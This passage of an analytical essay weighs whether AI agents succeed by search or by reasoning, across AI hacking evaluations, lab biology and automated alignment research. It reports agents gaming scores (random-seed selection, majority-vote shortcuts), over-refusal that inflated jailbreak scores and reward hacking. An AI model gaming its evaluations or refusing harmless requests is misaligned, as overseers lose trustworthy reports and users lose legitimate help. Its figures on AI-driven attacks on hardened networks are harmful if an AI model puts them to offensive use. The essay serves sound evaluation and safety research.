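Better proposals cut the cost by a factor of 200 in both rows. Many firms could pay $10,000 for a quieter fan, but hardly any would pay $5 million, so only the more capable agent is practical when checks are expensive. Search works best in fields where checks are cheap and fast, and for actors with large budgets.

The average cost also understates what an actor must spend to be confident of success. If checking is free, a 95% chance of success with the less capable agent costs about $30,000, three times the average. Time can be a tighter limit than money. If one test rig handles one prototype a day, 1,000 tests take almost three years and five take less than a week.

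### Cybersecurity, where software does the checking

Much of cybersecurity belongs in the table's top row, because a computer can run a program and record whether it failed, thousands of times a day. Evaluators often use "capture the flag" challenges, where the agent has to break into a small test system and retrieve a hidden string that proves it succeeded.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran several models on 39 such challenges with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1%, using about 21 tool calls per attempt, at $1.16 per success. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap model whose weights anyone can download, solved 86.4% with about 145 tool calls per attempt, at $1.45 per success. Tool calls are only a rough sign of search, since an agent also uses them to gather information. Still, the cheaper model came close by trying many more things, which fit within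 the spending limit because each one cost so little.

Extra spending helped less with defence than with attack. Raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit from $0.80 to $2.10 lifted its success on the attack challenges from 76.1% to 86.4%. On a task that required investigating the records of past attacks, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues attributed this to the need for disciplined use of tools. Another likely reason is that an agent can tell when it has captured a flag, but can't tell from a log entry alone whether it is the important one.

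*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of task, in a skilled person's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to 14.

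If each doubling of the budget brings the same gain, each gain takes twice as much additional budget as the last. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that long runs by several agent systems at first improved faster than repeated independent attempts would, but more slowly at large budgets. A rich actor would therefore do better to start many runs than to extend one indefinitely.

### A hardened network for $168

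The newest government measurement used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has stronger defences than AISI's earlier simulated networks and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the target in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

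*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The five hours in that title can't be typical, because *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the model's medians as 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429.

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least about 78%, with 95% confidence, so picking out the successful runs contributed almost nothing to the result. AISI describes the agents forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. That fits directed reasoning, but 73 million tokens also leave room for much search within each run. A budget of $168 would stop hardly anyone who had the model without its safeguards. How much of the work was search therefore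 matters less for judging who could afford it than for predicting which targets come next.

The difference matters particularly for targets with active defenders, which Zero Energy lacked. The network had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders. On a live network, a failed attempt can raise an alarm, so an attacker who checks an idea by trying it risks losing access altogether. Irregular's condition that attackers can retry without consequence fits someone testing a copy of a program at home much better than someone inside a monitored company. An agent that needs few attempts would lose less of its advantage against a watchful defender.

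Zorz lists other limitations. AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks.

Real products are harder than a simulated network. Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. But Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top tier. A perfect record on one simulated network is therefore a poor estimate of p for real systems.

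### Better discovery or more spending

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates the skill of finding a flaw from that of developing an exploit, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

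The evidence on exploits is fairly clear. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them measuring skill at exploits, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Discovery is harder to judge. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the number of flaws found is roughly the budget divided by the cost of finding one, and Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Either a better model or a bigger budget would produce the same spike. To separate the two effects, someone would need to give an earlier model the same credits and code.

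The nearest thing to such a comparison comes from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more problems than earlier tools, or more advanced ones. This is only one program, and the earlier tools had already led to fixes for the flaws that were easiest to find.

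Epoch AI also cites the startup AISLE, which says that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw that somebody has already singled out is much easier than finding it, just as most of Gick and Holyoak's students could use the fortress story once they knew it was relevant.

The clearest improvement in discovery was the lower cost of checking per real flaw. Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms, partly because it can often build a working exploit to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. If expert review costs $500 per report, for example, each real flaw costs $10,000 in review when one report in 20 is genuine, but $1,000 when one in two is. In the second case, the model does part of the verifier's job, and the same experts can handle ten times as many real flaws.

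### Biology, where the laboratory does the checking

In biology, a check often means growing cells and measuring what happens, which takes days or weeks, equipment, materials, and trained people. Results also vary, so one candidate may need several repeats. We can therefore infer little about risk in biology from successful search in cybersecurity. We can infer more from better proposals, which cut the cost from $5 million to $25,000 in the fan example, where checks were expensive.

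McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much a fast check helps. They gave six models expert-level questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and let them answer repeatedly. In one condition the models learned whether each answer was right, and in the other they learned only that it had been saved. Repeated answers raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with the feedback and 9.3 points without it. The models, questions and token limits were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the feedback.

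The same paper includes HealthBench, a medical benchmark graded against criteria written by physicians. Raising the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million added only about 0.3 points. AISI suggests that more compute helps little where feedback is weak or absent, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the models gained almost nothing even when they saw their score after every answer. HealthBench also tests medical conversations rather than laboratory work, so it is weak evidence about biology.

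Simulation can narrow the gap between the two fields. Suppose a detergent company wants an enzyme that works in cold water. The costs are the same as for the fan: $10 per proposal, $5,000 per laboratory test, and one good candidate in 1,000. A free simulation now screens the proposals and passes ten in every 1,000 on to the laboratory:

| Quality of the simulation | Proposals per success | Laboratory tests per success | Expected cost |
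|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 1,000 | 1,000 | $5,010,000 |
| Never rejects a good candidate | 1,000 | 10 | $60,000 |
| Rejects half of the good candidates | 2,000 | 20 | $120,000 |
| No better than chance | 100,000 | 1,000 | $6,000,000 |

Simulation removes most of the cost if it is moderately accurate, but adds to the cost if it is worthless. It tends to work best for properties of a single molecule, such as the shape of a protein, where there is plenty of data to learn from. It works less well for whole organisms, where many more processes interact. There is still a gap between finding something and knowing what it does. For example, Anthropic's agents found an enzyme system in DNA databases in 21 hours, but its function was still unknown weeks later.

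A threat model for biology therefore has to cover simulations and laboratory robots as well as language models. A robot such as Adam brings search within reach of more people by making each proposal cheaper to check, though it doesn't improve the proposals themselves.

### What a capability test can miss

A test with a small token budget can miss what an actor with a larger one could do. AISI's earlier simulated network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete it.

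The reverse mistake is to treat an expensive demonstration as something anyone can do now. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem at a cost of several million dollars, which is little evidence of what a student with the same model could do this year. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test with large budgets to see what well-resourced actors could achieve, and with small ones to see how accessible the capability is.

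Reported costs also need checking. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) traces a figure of $12,500 per attempt at The Last Ones to multiplying the 100-million-token limit by Mythos Preview's price for output. AISI later priced runs of that length at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Mythos Preview is a different model, but much of the gap probably arises because most tokens in a long run are text the model rereads, which costs far less than text it writes. A threat model based on the larger figure would have left out most of the people who could afford an attempt.

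The cost per success also depends on the token limit for each run. AISI and Irregular found that as the limit increases, this cost first falls because more runs get far enough to succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost is the best estimate of what a sensible attacker would pay per success.

### Novelty and budgets in safety frameworks

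In frontier safety frameworks, AI companies state which capabilities call for which precautions. A personal blog, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), paraphrases the cybersecurity threshold for the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework. In this paraphrase, a model reaches the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many hardened systems without a human guiding each step, or by planning and running an attack on a protected target given only a goal.

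This definition rules out two of the four explanations. Requiring unknown flaws excludes simple recall of published ones, and the conditions about people exclude close guidance. But the definition doesn't distinguish search from directed reasoning, and in the blog's paraphrase it sets no spending limit. A model that needs $50 per flaw and one that needs $5 million would both qualify, although far more people could misuse the first.

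The companies' test reports allow for repeated attempts in different ways. Epoch AI's benchmark notes show that OpenAI reports pass@12 on its capture-the-flag challenges and pass@16 on its simulated networks, while Anthropic reports pass@8 on a test involving financial contracts. Many other scores are pass@1. An agent with a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt would score 10% with one attempt, 57% with eight, 72% with 12 and 81% with 16.

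*CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, accepts such scores as legitimate upper limits for managing risk. It objects that the reports omit how many tokens and turns each task was allowed, so readers can't work out what resources the score required. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) also defends testing for the best possible performance, because a capability that now requires favourable conditions may soon be widespread. This is a good reason to run expensive tests, but estimating how soon the capability might become widespread requires knowing the resources used as well as the score.

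### If the harm is the same either way

The difference between search and reasoning doesn't matter to the victim of a single attack. A hospital whose computers have stopped working suffers the same harm and needs the same repairs whether the attacker's agent reasoned its way in or made a million guesses.

Forecasts, by contrast, depend on p and on how much time and money checking takes. This applies to forecasts of whether the same agent could succeed in a field with slow experiments, or for someone with $100 to spend. It also applies to forecasts for later years, because falling prices and further training can make today's expensive search cheap.

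Prices can fall quickly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that models whose weights anyone can download are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Developers also can't monitor downloaded copies, and users can often remove the safeguards easily.

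The lag may be longer for harder tasks, but it is still months rather than years. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that by late July an open model, Kimi K3, had done so in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who can retry freely would have to pay for only about ten runs, on average, to succeed once.

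Training can turn a rare success into a common one, as it did for AlphaZero. Suppose the price of a proposal falls from $10 to $2, and training raises the share of proposals that succeed from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If checking is free, the cost of a success falls from $10,000 to $200. If each proposal needs a $5,000 laboratory check, the cost falls from about $5 million to about $500,000. Cheaper proposals alone would have lowered that cost by less than 1%, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the higher success rate.

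## Why the difference matters for automating alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, including in situations their developers never tested. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that building superintelligent AI safely may take a huge amount of difficult work in very little time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. He hopes for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do this research at least as well as the top human experts.

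Agents have already beaten human researchers on some alignment tasks. What this implies for the rest of the field depends on whether they did it by search or by reasoning.

### The argument from missing scores

The case for doubt has four steps:

1. Search needs a score to decide which candidates to keep.
2. Many central alignment questions have no trusted score. One is whether a model that behaves well today will still do so in new situations.
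3. Strong selection on an imperfect score favours candidates that the score overrates.
4. An agent that succeeds by search on measurable tasks may therefore fail on the questions that matter most.

The second step is the least controversial. Baig, Joren and Benton point out in *TASTE* that research on misaligned AI often involves forecasting the risks of future systems, and that nobody has the true answers to check those forecasts against.

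The first step doesn't apply to an agent that works by directed reasoning, but people would still need a way to recognise that its idea was good.

### Selection on a noisy score

The third step follows from a short calculation. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus a scoring error, and the two are independent standard normal variables (bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.85, so the best score averages about 3.85 × √2, or 5.4. Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of the best score, and the winner's true quality is only about 2.7.

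| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Highest true quality among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

More search still helps in this case, although the winner's score averages twice its true quality however many candidates are searched. A second test with independent errors would reveal the overestimate, because the winner of 10,000 would average only 2.7 on it, whereas a test with the same errors would give 5.4 again.

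The result is worse when the errors have heavier tails, meaning very large errors are more common than under a bell curve. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 also exploits a flaw in the score that adds 20 points. Among 100 candidates there is usually no such exploit, and the winner's true quality averages about 1.6. Among 10,000 there are about ten, and one of them almost certainly wins. The winner is then effectively chosen from about ten candidates instead of 10,000, so its true quality averages only about 1.1, which is lower than when searching 100 candidates.

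The high scores that scheduling programs got by leaving out transactions were errors of this kind. With some heavy-tailed distributions, an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error, so the top-scoring candidate's true quality falls back towards the average of all candidates as the search grows.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Anthropic first tested automated alignment researchers on a problem with a clear score. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this by having a weak model label the training data for a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

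(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong student would score 80% after training on correct labels. If the student actually scores 75%, it has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods for predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

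Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become part of the search, because the agents could submit unlimited answers for scoring. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that start a training run), kept the one that scored best by chance, and used it to train the next model. In a separate mathematics task, agents found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without learning anything from the weak teacher. The team had tried to make the tasks resistant to such shortcuts but predicted none of the ones the agents used.

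The team tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks in mathematics and programming, adjusting only the methods' settings. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. Another highly rated method improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point in Anthropic's production system, too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they used the larger model poorly, but also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents started with.

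Some evidence from the same project suggests that the agents did more than search blindly. When the team let them organise their own work, the agents designed low-compute experiments to check a hypothesis before running full training. They did much worse when they had to choose from a large pool of specific ideas Claude had written in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. These observations come from development runs rather than a full experiment. They suggest that the agents reasoned well from results, but that their ideas were much less reliable before they had results. This matters for questions with no score, where people may get only the untested ideas.

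### Ten measurable failures

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

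*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in its first version, reports that five agents proposed between 44 and 221 methods for each failure. The agents worked for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, so the five cost up to about $960 per failure, not counting the processors.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

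(trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, which makes it harder to get a high score by exploiting one flawed benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly reduced general abilities. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants.

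The methods passed three tests of transfer:

- On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.
- They reduced bad behaviour for almost every failure in Petri, a tool that tests a model in open-ended simulated conversations.

These are good results for methods that need so few resources, but each test covered only one kind of failure. The team also required the unseen benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks used in the search. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, count as different mechanisms because a fix for one may not help with the other. The tests therefore don't show whether a method would work on a different kind of failure, or on one that nobody has a benchmark for.

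A smaller experiment in the first version shows that transfer can easily fail. Agents optimised a method on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second prompt injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse. It still closed 69.4% on the benchmark that the main study held back for its final test, so a single unseen benchmark can make a narrow method look general.

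Similar runs on jailbreaks produced a simple example of a scoring error. Two of the benchmarks rewarded refusals, so models could raise their scores by refusing more requests of every kind. With some methods, the model answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. The researchers caught these methods only because they had thought to include a separate check.

Chen and colleagues also ran Petri on methods from different places on the leaderboards for two failures. Lower scores are safer:

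| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Selecting methods on scoring errors would produce this pattern, since the top methods would differ mostly in luck or in how well they suited the benchmarks. But the models may also have been too small to become much safer, and four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right.

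The benchmark score and the Petri audit also gave conflicting results when the team accepted only proposals that another model judged sufficiently surprising. An evaluator with only the benchmarks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both sycophancy and power seeking. For sycophancy, this filter raised the winner's benchmark score from 23% to 34%, but the winner did worse in Petri and was barely safer than the untrained model. For power seeking, the benchmark score stayed at 41%, but the winner was much safer in Petri.

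### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the researchers closed 20%. This comparison makes the difference look larger than it was, because it sets the agents' best methods against the average human idea. The best human idea for deception that passed the ability checks closed more than half of the gap.

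More importantly, the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents received a score after every attempt. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, so their first proposals were generally no better. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. The experiment is good evidence that search with feedback can beat expert ideas without feedback, but it doesn't show that agents have better ideas.

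The agents relied heavily on known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one approach built on a 2023 paper. Removing the initial literature review lowered the best sycophancy score from 29.4% to 20.7%, although each condition had only one run. Starting from a human idea made no difference on average over 30 runs. This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong project, where giving each agent a different broad direction helped considerably. But when Chen and colleagues gave five agents different human ideas for jailbreaks, the variety disappeared within about 20 proposals. By the second half of the run, most proposals came from one family of methods, as they did when the agents shared a single idea or had none.

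In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This matters because developers would want to use today's models to align stronger ones. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test.

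### TASTE and what experts agree on

Much of alignment research is deciding what to work on, before there are any results to score. *TASTE*, also from August 2026, tests whether models can do this. Anthropic explains that on tasks this hard to check, human judgement must serve as the correct answer, even though experts often disagree.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The resulting benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, each scored at least two points apart by one researcher with strong confidence, with a limit on how often each proposal appears. Other researchers' scores agreed with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5.

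With 92 pairs, the margin of error on a 60% score is about ten points either way, and the true margin is wider because the pairs share proposals. Even the best model may therefore have done no better than guessing. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reported a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A score slightly below 50% could easily be bad luck, but the rerun gives no sign that newer models do better.

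*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but selection on an imperfect score would produce this kind of fault.

The human figure also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering, barely better than chance. In 17% of their disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and only an experiment could settle most of those. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion,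 and doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

A model's agreement with experts can show whether it could stand in for a colleague who gives quick feedback, but it can't show whether the preferred project would have succeeded, because nobody carried out the proposals. If the experts share a mistake, a model scores higher by making the same mistake than by avoiding it.

*TastyBench* uses how fast a paper gains citations instead of expert preference. This avoids asking experts, but citations measure influence, and a popular method can still be wrong.

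*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses the results of experiments instead. A model designs experiments on a fixed machine learning problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the score depends on how much compute the model needs to match an expert. The best expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

The *TasteVal* result is better evidence of directed reasoning than a high final score would be, because the benchmark rewards reaching the same outcome with fewer or cheaper experiments. It counts against the idea that agents succeed at research only by trying more things. But every *TasteVal* task has a score, and the researchers chose the problems. The contrast with *TASTE* is therefore consistent with the argument from missing scores, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways for the contrast to prove it.

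### Checkable research first, or plausible errors

Carlsmith accepts that some alignment research is hard to evaluate and proposes starting with the part that isn't. He argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of experimental work on evaluation methods. For example, they could study how training generalises to new situations or develop tools that show what a model is doing internally. Better evaluation methods would make it safer to automate research that people currently can't check.

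At first, this plan only requires agents to be good at measurable tasks, so success by search is enough if the measurements are sound. The ten-failure study is a modest example of the kind of work the plan requires, since its side experiments revealed which benchmarks were too narrow.

Alignment researcher John Wentworth and others worry that AI will, without any intent to deceive, produce research that is wrong but looks right to the people checking it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop a version of this worry in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which agents help build the evidence that each new generation of AI is safe, and take over more of the research with each generation. They argue that this could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

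Part of Bowkis and colleagues' argument concerns errors that studies share. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to have many shared errors, because the agents share weights and training data, the studies share methods, and the people checking the studies share biases. Human research has this problem too, but people differ from each other more than copies of one model do.

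Reading the agents' work more carefully may not be enough. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred code changes with dense, technical explanations. Researchers who read the logs often formed wrong impressions. The agents also often misunderstood the intent behind an alignment question once the team had turned it into a number to maximise.

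The two sides disagree mainly about how far skill at checkable research carries over. A LessWrong commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that even ordinary science depends on conceptual work. If so, training AI mainly on experimental results won't produce a good scientist unless it also happens to teach conceptual skill. The commenter expects companies to work on conceptual skill anyway, because they want AI that does good science. That would help Carlsmith's plan. But companies would probably judge their progress by working products and successful experiments, which might never reveal a mistaken forecast about a future system.

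### Tests that would separate the explanations

The most direct test of the first step is to give agents the same failures, literature and computing budget as in the ten-failure study, but withhold all benchmark results until they have submitted one final method. The drop in quality would show how much the agents had depended on feedback. These runs would also be a fairer comparison with the 28 researchers, who had to submit their ideas without seeing results.

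A second test would use failures that the agents had not seen during the search. Trying a sycophancy fix on deception isn't enough, because a good fix for one problem may have no reason to work on another. The evaluator should test the agents as well as their methods. An agent that has worked on nine failures could get only five attempts at a tenth, and the evaluator could compare its results with those of an agent that starts without notes from the first nine. The tenth failure should be invented and have no published fix, so that the agent can rely less on recall. For example, researchers could train a model to give worse answers whenever a question contains a date.

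Agents could also predict the result of each experiment before running it. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents already had to write a short paper about each method before training, without any results, so adding a forecast would take almost no extra work. If an agent ranked 150 methods by forecasts that were no better than chance, the eventual winner would be in its top five about 3% of the time. A much better record would suggest that the agent understood what made the methods work. The forecasts should cover the final audit as well as the benchmark score, because an agent that can predict only the score may just have learned the benchmark's flaws.

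Predictions can also make it possible to score some questions that otherwise go unscored, though slowly. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. An agent could predict which of ten fixes will last, and the researchers could train the models and find out. People can't yet run such an experiment on systems much more capable than today's. For those systems, they could rely only on the agent's record on questions they could check, and on any reasons they have to think the new question is similar.
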